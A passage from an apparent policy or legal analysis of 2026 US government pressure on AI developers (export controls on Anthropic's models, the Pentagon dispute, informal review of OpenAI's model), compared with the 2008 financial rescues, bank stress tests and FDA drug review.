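Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, then users with access can obtain something that export controls are meant to protect. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing this argument, since it has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation.

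The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code that programmers wrote from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. This is slow and difficult, and the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. It is hard to see why the possibility of distilling a model should justify stricter treatment. Distillation also takes a very large number of queries, so the danger would justify limits on bulk use or checks on suspicious customers much more easily than a ban on all foreign users.

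Rozenshtein offers the government a different theory, based on what the model produces. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the controlled items include equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model's instructions for building such a tool might therefore be technology, and sending them to a foreign user would plainly release them. The Harvard Law Review objects that Commerce put the licence requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items they would help someone build. Rozenshtein also recognises that the theory could justify cutting off all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute. The obvious remedy under this theory is a better filter, which is a large part of what Anthropic supplied.

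The government's claim is strongest for the weights, which Rozenshtein calls the actual technology. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the people best able to fix the safeguards. Fable would have stayed on sale. The part of the letter that took it off the market depended on the most doubtful reading of the rules.

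Other laws would not have solved the problem easily. The Commerce Department could have added model weights to its published control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the category. The Treasury has applied its sanctions powers to some cloud services, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from those powers, and a model's answers arguably qualify. The export regulations have a similar exception for widely distributed software, and Anthropic could have tried to use it.

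Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers, the American legal-software company Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its product, and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 export Act. The Act exempts export decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their statutory authority or violated the Constitution. This is harder than showing that they explained their decision poorly.

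Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. The government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide, and Legion can reply that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. The status of the suit since its filing is unclear.

### The government as a customer

Soon after the June order, Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, identified government purchasing as another source of pressure. In the order, the president disclaimed any compulsory licence for releasing a model, but the government can still decide which models it buys. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) describes three ways officials could make a voluntary test a condition of selling to the government.

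Congress could write the condition into law, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Many vendors then made their ordinary products accessible because that was cheaper than maintaining a separate government version. The president could instead order agencies to add a condition to their contracts. The Energy Department already treats compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles as material to whether a company can win a contract and be paid.

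The third way, which needs no new rule, is for an agency to give a bidder a better score if its model has been through the government's review. Tillipman calls this a "discriminator", as opposed to a "floor" that every bidder must meet, and expects the discriminator to become a floor. Once a company has lost a contract to a rival with a tested model, it will have its own model tested before the next competition. When all the serious bidders have done so, an agency loses little by making the test compulsory. Federal programmes for cloud security and contractors' cybersecurity became requirements in much the same way.

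Buyers have their own reasons to go along with this. Few agencies can judge how good a model is at hacking, and no purchasing official wants to have chosen the model behind a major cyberattack. The conditions can also reach developers that have no government contract. A consultancy that builds a service on someone else's model has to certify that the service meets the agency's terms, and it risks liability under the False Claims Act if it certifies falsely, so it will ask the developer for the same promises. A losing bidder can challenge the published terms of a competition or the agency's scoring, but it may never get to examine the classified benchmark behind the score.

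Much of this was a forecast, but by June companies had already seen how far the government would go as a customer. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what happened when the department wanted those limits removed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to permit "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to national security and designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without the limits.

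Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on two statutes that require challenges to be filed in different courts, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in the California case. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute deals with an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that an under secretary wrote after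 Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the same under secretary emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September. It found "ample support" for the designation, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers anyone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, so a supplier could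 be a risk without intending any harm. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing to enforce a contractual limit that the department considers unreasonable.

The government says the two designations are separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The rulings can coexist as interpretations of two differently worded statutes, but they are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, since Lin found violations where the appeals court found none. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.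 For now, the designation under the 2018 Act stands, but Lin ruled against the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This was a serious concern for the department and a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. But it did not justify making a company that sells office furniture to the army stop using Claude in its own accounts department.

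Other developers could see what the dispute cost Anthropic. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company about it, and Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Tillipman thinks this helps explain why developers welcomed a voluntary review so readily in June, since all of them wanted more government work. Lin had temporarily blocked the measures by then, so companies could still hope that judges would protect them. The September ruling weakened that hope, at least for companies that insist on limits in their military contracts.

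### Requests with a threat behind them

The government sent OpenAI a request about GPT-5.6 rather than an export letter. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company objected to government reviews as a "long-term default" but presented compliance as the best way to get the model to more people. Officials had no need to threaten OpenAI openly, because Anthropic's models were still under export controls.

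Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, defended the use of informal threats in *Agency Threats* (2011). Wu meant the warning letters, speeches and press releases in which an agency tells companies that it may act if they continue some practice. Wu thought such threats make most sense when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, as when a technology or business model is new. A formal rule written then may rest on a wrong guess and be hard to undo, and doing nothing may let harm spread. A warning can change behaviour while the agency is still learning. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in mature industries.

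Frontier AI fits that description well. In June there was no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity, and a rule drafted that month might have been obsolete by the autumn. The request to OpenAI was also easy to reverse and lasted only 12 days. But Wu's defence works best when an agency warns a whole industry about a practice it objects to. Other developers could learn from the GPT-5.6 episode that officials might delay a launch, but not what OpenAI had to do to end the delay. The defence also weakens with each review, because an agency that has reviewed several models knows more than it did at the first and has less excuse for not writing down what it wants.

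The policy researcher Jerry Brito replied to Wu in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), arguing that agencies that regulate by threat escape the procedures and judicial review meant to restrain them. The Anthropic litigation provides an example. After Trump's announcement in February, the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA and two other agencies suspended or removed Claude. Judge Lin ruled in these agencies' favour on one claim because the evidence did not show that these steps were final decisions. If a court may treat an agency's removal of a product as too provisional to review, a phone call asking a company to wait will be even harder to challenge.

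Courts do hear some challenges to government threats. In 2024 the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association proceed with a claim that a New York official had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its views. A developer relying on that decision would have to show that officials were trying to suppress speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. Officials who delay a model because it is good at hacking can also cite a reason unrelated to anyone's opinions.

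Several writers have concluded that the government now has what amounts to a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 confirm its author's earlier prediction that the June order would function as one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, uses the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" and notes that it is unclear which models the unpublished framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

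The label accurately describes the commercial effect but not OpenAI's legal position. OpenAI would have broken no known law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it would have risked receiving a letter like Anthropic's, after which continuing to serve foreigners could have been a crime. A company refused a licence usually gets a decision it can appeal, whereas OpenAI had only a request, which it had agreed to follow.

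### Why companies seldom sue

Much of the government's leverage came from the time it takes to get relief in court. In the supply-chain dispute, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days after filing, which is fast for a federal court. The export controls on Fable lasted 18 days. If Anthropic had sued on the evening the letter arrived and a judge had moved just as quickly, the controls would have ended only one day earlier. A judge can issue a temporary order sooner, but may hesitate to overrule a national security claim within hours. The appeals court in Washington took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's emergency request, and described the company's stake as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

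A developer may also want things from the officials it would be suing, such as contracts, early meetings about its next model, and a say in rules that are still being written. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that when reporters asked about Legion's suit, Anthropic referred them to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Retaliation was also a realistic worry. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth greeted the export letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, although the letter came from the Commerce Department and its stated reasons were unrelated to the Pentagon's contracts.

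Yet a lawsuit need not end a company's relations with the government. Anthropic sued in March, and the government kept working with it. By mid-April its chief executive was discussing Mythos with senior White House officials. The more important difference between March and June was probably what Anthropic could get by negotiating. The February measures were permanent and threatened a large share of its revenue, and Anthropic could avoid them only by giving up limits it considered essential. In June it could recover its products within weeks by improving a safeguard and promising to cooperate.

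A ruling on the June letter would help every developer by establishing whether Commerce can treat access to a model as an export. But the company that brought the case would alone pay the legal fees, lose sales and incur official displeasure, while its competitors went on selling. The government also has reasons to avoid a ruling, since it could lose a power that works well enough as a threat. Both sides can therefore do better by settling, and the next company to receive such a letter will know no more about its legality than Anthropic did.

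## How one deal shapes the next: the rescues of 2008 and after

Companies study the deals their competitors make with the government, even though those deals do not legally bind them, because they expect to face the same officials. In 2008, US officials dealt with one failing financial firm after another, often over a weekend, and people with money at stake used each deal to try to predict the next.

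Financial firms are unusually sensitive to such guesses. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* explains that a bank borrows from people who can ask for their money back at any time and lends it out for years. If enough of them fear that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its loans are sound. Expectations about what officials will do can therefore make a bank fail or keep it open. AI companies don't depend on confidence in quite this way, so a surprise in the review of AI models should do less damage.

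### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank, ran short of cash in the second week of March 2008. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, normally lends only to commercial banks. But section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, a Depression-era provision, let it lend to others in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed approved an emergency loan for Bear on Friday 14 March. By Sunday evening officials had arranged for JPMorgan Chase to buy Bear at $2 a share, though the shares had closed at $30 that Friday. A week later JPMorgan raised its offer to $10 to win over angry shareholders.

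Bear's directors wanted to avoid bankruptcy, and JPMorgan wanted protection against mortgage assets it could not value in a weekend. Officials wanted Bear's lenders and trading partners to get their money on Monday, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson wanted a price low enough that nobody could say he had rescued the shareholders. Because Section 13(3) allowed the Federal Reserve to make loans but not to buy the assets itself, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $29 billion to a new company, which bought about $30 billion of Bear's assets. JPMorgan agreed to absorb roughly the first $1 billion of any losses.

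People who had lent to other investment banks could easily conclude that in a rescue, shareholders might lose most of their money but lenders would get theirs back. Lehman Brothers was bigger than Bear Stearns, so officials seemed to have even more reason to save it.

Lehman ran out of willing lenders six months later. On Friday 12 September Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, called in the heads of the big Wall Street firms and told them not to expect public money. They wanted the firms to take on Lehman's worst assets so that the British bank Barclays could buy the rest. Barclays needed someone to guarantee Lehman's trades until its own shareholders could vote on the purchase. The British regulator would not waive the vote, nobody supplied the guarantee, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

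Officials later said that section 13(3) required good collateral and that Lehman had too little. The economist Laurence Ball, who examined the records, concluded that Lehman probably had enough and that officials had never properly worked out whether it did. Lenders could not have predicted from the law whether the Fed would lend to Lehman, because a borrower had to secure the loan "to the satisfaction of the Federal reserve bank", which left the decision to officials.

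Some critics blame the March rescue of Bear Stearns for the damage in September. *Against Regulatory Displacement* (Lipson, 2015) opens with the line "They should have let Bear Stearns fail". Critics usually argue that the rescue made Lehman's lenders complacent, so they kept lending and did not prepare for a bankruptcy. Some evidence supports this. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that investors treated as nearly as safe as a bank account, still held $785 million of Lehman's debt when Lehman went bankrupt. Its portfolio manager later told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had assumed the government would step in. The fund's losses set off a run on other money market funds.

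But many of Lehman's lenders were much less confident. Throughout the summer it cost far more to insure Lehman's debt than that of stronger banks, and some trading partners were already taking their business elsewhere. Those who kept lending also had a reason that didn't depend on a rescue, because the Fed had been letting investment banks borrow from it overnight since the weekend of the Bear sale. The critics must also assume that a Bear bankruptcy in March would have done less harm than Lehman's did. Bear was smaller than Lehman, but the Fed had only just created the overnight lending that would have helped other firms survive Bear's failure.

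The economist John Taylor argued that the stock market collapsed that autumn because of uncertainty about what the government would do, not because of Lehman's bankruptcy. Zaring (2010) reports this view in *The Post-Crisis and Its Critics* without endorsing it. It is hard to reconcile with the run on money market funds, which began before Paulson had announced a general plan. But the government's inconsistency plausibly did harm under either explanation. Lenders could have planned for a rule that the Fed would always rescue large investment banks, or that it never would, though both rules have serious drawbacks. The Bear rescue probably made Lehman's failure more surprising and therefore worse, though this doesn't mean that officials should have let Bear fail.

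### AIG and the nine banks

A subsidiary of the insurance company AIG had sold what amounted to insurance against losses on mortgage debt. As the debt fell in value, the subsidiary's customers demanded cash. According to the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the main appeals court ruling on the rescue, AIG told the New York Fed on 12 September that it needed between $13 billion and $18 billion, but by the end of the weekend it needed more than $75 billion.

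On Tuesday 16 September, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Fed offered AIG $85 billion under section 13(3), its largest loan ever under that section. In return it asked for interest at 8.5 percentage points above the rate banks charged each other, a claim on AIG's assets, a new chief executive, and 79.9% of the company's equity. Officials wanted to prevent a second collapse in two days without seeming to reward the company. AIG's board met that day, and all but one director thought the terms unfavourable but better than bankruptcy.

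Section 13(3) did not mention equity, and according to the Federal Circuit, AIG was the only borrower as of 2017 that had ever given up equity for a loan under it. But nine days before the AIG rescue, the Treasury had taken the right to buy the same share, 79.9%, of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of the US mortgage market.

By Tuesday night, lenders to large financial firms had seen officials protect them in March, abandon them on Monday and protect them again a day later, so they could not easily infer a rule. Executives could at least see that a rescue would be expensive if a firm negotiated it alone at the last minute. Within a week Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the last two big independent investment banks, had become bank holding companies, accepting closer supervision by the Fed in exchange for more secure access to its loans.

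Paulson now asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets, in a bill that would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. When the House voted down a revised version on 29 September, the Dow Jones share index fell 778 points. Four days later, Congress passed another version, which allowed some judicial review and let the Treasury buy almost any financial asset if it considered the purchase necessary for stability. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks.

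On 13 October Paulson called in the heads of nine large banks and asked them to sell the government $125 billion of preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and usually carry no vote. The dividend was 5% a year, rising to 9% after five years. All nine signed that day, also accepting limits on executive pay and giving the government warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later. Some of the banks badly needed capital, but others, such as Wells Fargo, objected that they did not. Officials wanted all nine to take part so that accepting the money would not identify the weak ones. In talking points that became public the next year, they warned that a bank that declined could expect its regulator to make it take capital anyway.

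Officials still applied heavy pressure, but this time they offered every bank the same terms and had clear authority from Congress. Posner and Vermeule call the Treasury's power to buy the shares "unassailable". The terms also outlasted the emergency meeting. The Treasury published them the next day as a $250 billion programme, and about 700 banks eventually took part. The change even helped AIG. In November the Treasury invested in the company too, and the Fed cut the margin on its loan from 8.5 percentage points to 3.

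Officials then found further uses for their new power. In December, after a bill to help the carmakers failed in Congress, the Treasury lent them money from the bank fund. The Treasury relied on the law's broad definition of a "financial institution", which could include companies that offered car loans.

The rescues cost less than many people had feared. Solomon and Zaring cite a 2017 estimate that the government had paid out $623 billion and received about $698 billion back. The government took a large risk of losing the money, so this return does not prove the deals were good investments. They also describe a "nasty" aftermath at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, where officials kept renegotiating the original rescue and shareholders sued over the later terms. Elsewhere the government's role shrank. Zaring argued in 2010 that the government had begun to behave much like any other investor, and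 that fears of permanent control over private business were exaggerated.

### How far the law limited the deals

The law professors Steven Davidoff (now Davidoff Solomon) and David Zaring called this approach "regulation by deal" in an article of that title. *Davidoff & Zaring on the government’s response to the financial crisis*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, reproduces their summary. In it, they describe a government team, largely former investment bankers, that treated each rescue as a transaction, used contracts to avoid some legal limits, and cared more about completing the current deal than about consistency with the last one. But they thought the law still structured the deals, and that officials stretched the law but did not break it.

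Davidoff saw the same stretching in company law. His *Puzzled by the government's response to the financial crisis?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) describes how dealmakers in the rescues of Bear Stearns, AIG and Wachovia used unusually strong terms to stop rival bids or shareholder opposition from undoing an agreement. They assumed that judges in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, would not interfere during a panic. Davidoff wondered whether lawyers would start using such terms in ordinary mergers.

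Posner and Vermeule thought the law mattered much less. They argued that in a serious emergency, legislators and judges know too little and move too slowly to do anything except give the executive broad power and hope for the best. They called this the "Schmittian" view, after the German jurist Carl Schmitt, and contrasted it with the "Madisonian" view that the executive should wait for Congress or take only temporary steps until Congress meets. In their account, politics still restrains officials. President Bush's administration was unpopular by 2008 and deferred to Congress more than it had after the attacks of September 2001. In an earlier book on terrorism, Posner and Vermeule had also argued that the executive deserves deference when it balances liberty against security. Posner said that Davidoff and Zaring saw legal constraints where he and Vermeule saw "black and gray holes". Black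 holes are areas the law does not reach, and gray holes are areas where legal limits exist but are too weak to change what officials do.

The AIG deal supports Posner and Vermeule's argument. They describe it as a loan in form but a purchase in substance, and the statute authorised only loans. They also cite a plan the next year to insure buyers of bad assets, in which officials read a $30 billion limit on an agency's liabilities as permitting $850 billion.

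But the law clearly had some effect. The New York Fed had to create a company to buy Bear's assets because it could not buy them itself, and Paulson had to ask Congress for $700 billion because the Fed's resources were not enough. Lehman fits either account, depending on whether officials believed that the law prevented a loan. The law seems to have influenced the form of the deals and the amount of money available much more than the price officials charged a particular company. A company negotiating a rescue cares a great deal about that price, and the law gave AIG little protection.

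Rasmussen, a law professor at the University of Southern California, supports a compromise in which courts stay out of a rescue during the crisis and review it afterwards. A lawsuit over the AIG rescue tested whether this can work. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, controlled by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011, seeking more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders.

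After a 37-day trial, Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no authority to take AIG's equity. The evidence included an email in which the New York Fed's outside lawyers wrote, the day after the deal, that the government was "on thin ice and they know it" but asked who would challenge it. Wheeler also found that officials had treated AIG much more harshly than other firms with similar problems. He still awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. The result plainly troubled him. If a rescued company can never show a loss, officials can demand any terms they like in a rescue without the government owing damages later.

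In 2017 the Federal Circuit set aside Wheeler's ruling without deciding whether the Fed had broken the law. It held that any claim over the equity belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, and AIG's board had already refused to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, nine and a half years after AIG accepted the terms, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. Future officials therefore had no appeals court ruling on whether they could demand equity for such a loan, but they knew that the Fed had done so and that the government had kept the money.

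### The 2009 stress test

In February 2009 Geithner, by then treasury secretary, proposed to examine all the largest banks at once. Investors did not trust the banks' accounts and could not tell which banks would survive a deeper recession. The Fed and other regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. More than 150 staff assessed how much each company would lose over two years if the economy followed the average private forecast, and if it did considerably worse.

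Regulators published their method on 24 April and the results, bank by bank, on 7 May. In the worse scenario the 19 firms would lose about $600 billion. Nine had enough capital to absorb their losses and still meet the standard. The other ten needed another $75 billion between them, including $34 billion for Bank of America and $5.5 billion for Citigroup. They had until November to raise it, and if private investors refused, the Treasury would supply the capital on terms it had announced in February. Nine of the ten raised the money without that offer, but GMAC, the former finance arm of General Motors, needed more government money.

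Unlike in the AIG deal, every bank faced the same scenarios and the same minimum, and investors could see how far each one fell short. But the banks still bargained. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Fed had first put Citigroup's shortfall at around $35 billion and Bank of America's at more than $50 billion, and had reduced both after the banks objected. Some of the objections may have been right, since the banks knew about planned sales and recent profits that the first estimates left out. Publishing the method does not prevent this kind of argument, but it lets outsiders compare the result with the stated rules.

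Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed, later called the test a turning point in the crisis. The banks' success in raising private capital supports that view. But share prices had started to recover in March, before the results came out, and the Fed was also buying bonds on a huge scale. The Treasury's promise to cover any capital shortfall may have reassured investors as much as the information did. In a 2010 study, the New York Fed economists Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found that investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. The shares of banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse when the results came out, so the test did give investors some new information.

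The test began as an emergency measure that no statute specifically required. In 2010 Congress required large banks to undergo annual stress tests, and the Fed later used the results to set how much capital each bank must hold. The bargaining then moved into public channels. In December 2024 banking groups sued the Fed, arguing that it should have put its models and scenarios out for public comment. The Fed had kept much of the detail secret out of concern that banks would adjust their holdings to suit the test, and the same concern applies to tests of AI models.

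Publishing each bank's results was unusual. Zaring (2023), in *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation*, describes ordinary bank regulation as secret and beyond court review, yet observes that banks prosper under it. This seriously challenges the view that secret oversight must be bad for business. Banks probably prosper despite the secrecy because they deal with the same regulators for years and learn what they expect. AI developers may eventually reach that point, but in June 2026 Anthropic and the officials it dealt with disagreed even about whether the government had approved Fable 5.

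### What Dodd-Frank closed off, and the bank failures of 2023

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which made the stress tests compulsory, also banned emergency loans like those the Fed made to Bear Stearns and AIG in 2008. The Fed may now use section 13(3) only through a programme with broad eligibility, and a 2015 Fed rule requires that at least five firms be eligible. The Fed needs the treasury secretary's approval and enough collateral to protect taxpayers, and it may not lend to insolvent firms or design a programme to save a single company.

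Congress created a standing emergency power for large financial firms whose failure would threaten the whole system. The Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, normally have to recommend its use by two-thirds votes. The treasury secretary then decides, and a court has 24 hours to review the decision if the firm objects. The FDIC winds up the firm, and the firm's shareholders and creditors bear the losses.

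Critics disagreed about whether Congress had gone too far or not far enough. In 2010 The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Return to ‘Regulation by Deal’?* asked whether the discretion the bill left to the Fed would bring the deals back. Solomon and Zaring, by contrast, argued that limits like those Congress set will either hold the government back or push it into more extreme legal arguments, because nobody can know what the next crisis will need.

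Silicon Valley Bank, which had over $200 billion in assets, provided a test in March 2023. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and most of its deposits were far above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit. On 9 March its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. On Sunday 12 March officials closed a second bank, Signature, and announced that depositors at both banks would get all their money. They relied on a "systemic risk exception" that Congress had written in 1991, which required two-thirds votes at the Fed and the FDIC and the treasury secretary's agreement. The same evening the Fed announced a programme that let eligible banks borrow for up to a year against the face value of government bonds.

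The limits held, in that the Fed published one set of terms for all banks rather than negotiating a private loan with one. Officials still acted within a weekend, which counts against Solomon and Zaring's fear that the law would leave them unable to respond.

The limits left depositors at other banks unsure whether officials would protect them too. On 16 March Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told senators that officials would do so only if they again found a risk to the whole system. Five days later she said that similar action could be justified if smaller banks suffered runs, and the next day she said she was not considering insurance for all deposits. Depositors could learn from the law who would decide and by what vote, but not what the decision would be. Also on 16 March, 11 large banks, encouraged by officials, deposited $30 billion at the struggling First Republic Bank, an arrangement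 for which the law had no procedure. The deposits delayed the bank's failure until 1 May, when JPMorgan bought most of it.

Stress testing also missed the problem. Congress had raised the size threshold for regular testing in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank was not due for its first test until 2024. Even a precise and fair test can cover the wrong risk if it is written in advance. The bank might well have passed an earlier test, because the main scenarios of those years assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession.

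### Four ways a deal becomes a precedent

Deals influence later ones through the expectations they create, the terms negotiators copy, the institutions officials build, and codification, when a legislature or agency turns a practice into a rule.

Expectations can change companies' behaviour even without a crisis. In *Regulation by Settlement*, Turk studied the large penalties that US agencies negotiated with banks and other companies over bribery, mortgage securities and the rigging of interest rates. Agencies often based these cases on new readings of the law. Judges seldom reviewed those readings because few companies would risk a trial, especially after a criminal conviction destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. After several similar settlements, other companies treated them as rules. Turk writes that such companies must assume that "the law is what regulators will do".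 Turk credits the settlements with letting agencies keep up with changing markets, but finds that they leave companies unsure where the legal limits are.

AI companies are in a similar position. Since June, a developer whose model is good at hacking has been able to expect a request for early access and perhaps a delay, but it doesn't know what would trigger an order or how long one would last. The 2026 restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and a company and its customers might plan for the next ones to be as short, as Lehman's lenders planned for a rescue like Bear's. A hospital that relied on one model for its network defences would be badly placed if the next restriction lasted three months.

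Negotiators copy terms because it saves time. The Treasury used one set of preferred-share terms for hundreds of banks, and a 79.9% government stake appeared in two rescues within ten days. In the reviews of 2026, the recurring term is a list of early users, which appears in the June order, the partial return of Mythos 5 and the GPT-5.6 preview. Such a list suits a model that could help attackers, but it would do much less about a model that might delete its users' files, since trusted users would face that danger too. Officials who are short of time may use the list anyway because they already have one.

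Secrecy also gives officials an advantage when they copy terms from earlier deals. A bank that wanted capital in late October 2008 could read the terms that the first nine banks had accepted. A developer negotiating over a model knows only its own earlier promises and what other companies have published, while officials know every deal they have made. Officials can therefore ask for the strictest term any company has accepted, and the developer cannot cite a milder one it hasn't seen.

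New institutions can make a temporary response permanent. Cunningham and Zaring observed in *The Three or Four Approaches to Financial Regulation* (2009) that reformers were debating grand plans although a new system, which they called "the model we currently have", already existed. During the crisis, officials had put the Fed at the centre of regulation, pushed the Securities and Exchange Commission aside and overseen the end of the big independent investment banks.

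For AI, the equivalent choice was which agency would review the models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had announced in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI were joining OpenAI and Anthropic in its testing agreements, and said it had completed more than 40 assessments. Tillipman considers it a mistake that the June order left the designation of covered models to the National Security Agency instead. The NSA understands the threat, but a civilian standards office is better suited to running a test that may determine who can sell to the government. Moving the work later will be harder once the NSA has hired testers, built secure facilities and accumulated results it cannot share.

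Tillipman also describes two federal security programmes that show how rules can be codified without a crisis. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. It began in 2011 as guidance from the White House budget office, intended to save agencies from repeating the same checks. In practice, cloud companies soon needed its approval to sell to the government, and Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022.

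The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for defence contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order on how agencies should handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Defense Department later decided that contractors should have to prove they were protecting such information, and created a set of security levels. Contractors objected for years and won a simpler, slower version. The rule that puts the requirement into defence contracts took effect in November 2025.

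Neither programme started as a general requirement to hold a certificate, and both lasted through several changes of president. That supports Tillipman's forecast that voluntary AI review will become a condition of federal business, and it may later become a legal duty. But these programmes took more than a decade to reach their final form, while developers release new frontier models every few months. If AI review follows the same course, companies will spend years effectively bound by a practice that gives them few of the protections of a formal rule.

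Cloud companies could read FedRAMP's security requirements, and contractors could contest CMMC because they knew what it would require. But Tillipman warns that if the AI framework becomes entrenched in the same way, it will do so with a classified standard. In 2009 Cunningham and Zaring suggested that Congress might keep the useful changes that officials had improvised and reverse the others. Dodd-Frank did some of both, and legislators could choose because they knew what AIG and the banks had agreed to. Congress cannot make the same choices about the AI deals until the government shows it the terms.

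## Safety review under time pressure: the evidence from medicines

It is hard to say how well officials judged the danger under time pressure in September 2008, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Lehman had been rescued. Hurried decisions about medicines are easier to check. When a regulator lets patients have a drug early, researchers often run large trials afterward that show whether the regulator was right. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also worked to review deadlines since 1992, so researchers can compare the drugs it approved just before a deadline with the rest.

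The comparison with AI is imperfect because regulators in a pandemic usually hurry to let a product out, whereas in June 2026 the Commerce Department pulled two products back. Moving too fast at Commerce may therefore take away a useful tool, rather than give patients a useless treatment, as it may at the FDA. But officials at both agencies had to decide on thin evidence while people around them pressed for a particular answer.

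### The ordinary standard and the emergency one

A company may normally sell a new drug only after the FDA approves it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* (2018). The law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. This usually means randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that testing in people typically takes five to ten years, and that about 90% of the drugs promising enough to enter it are never approved.

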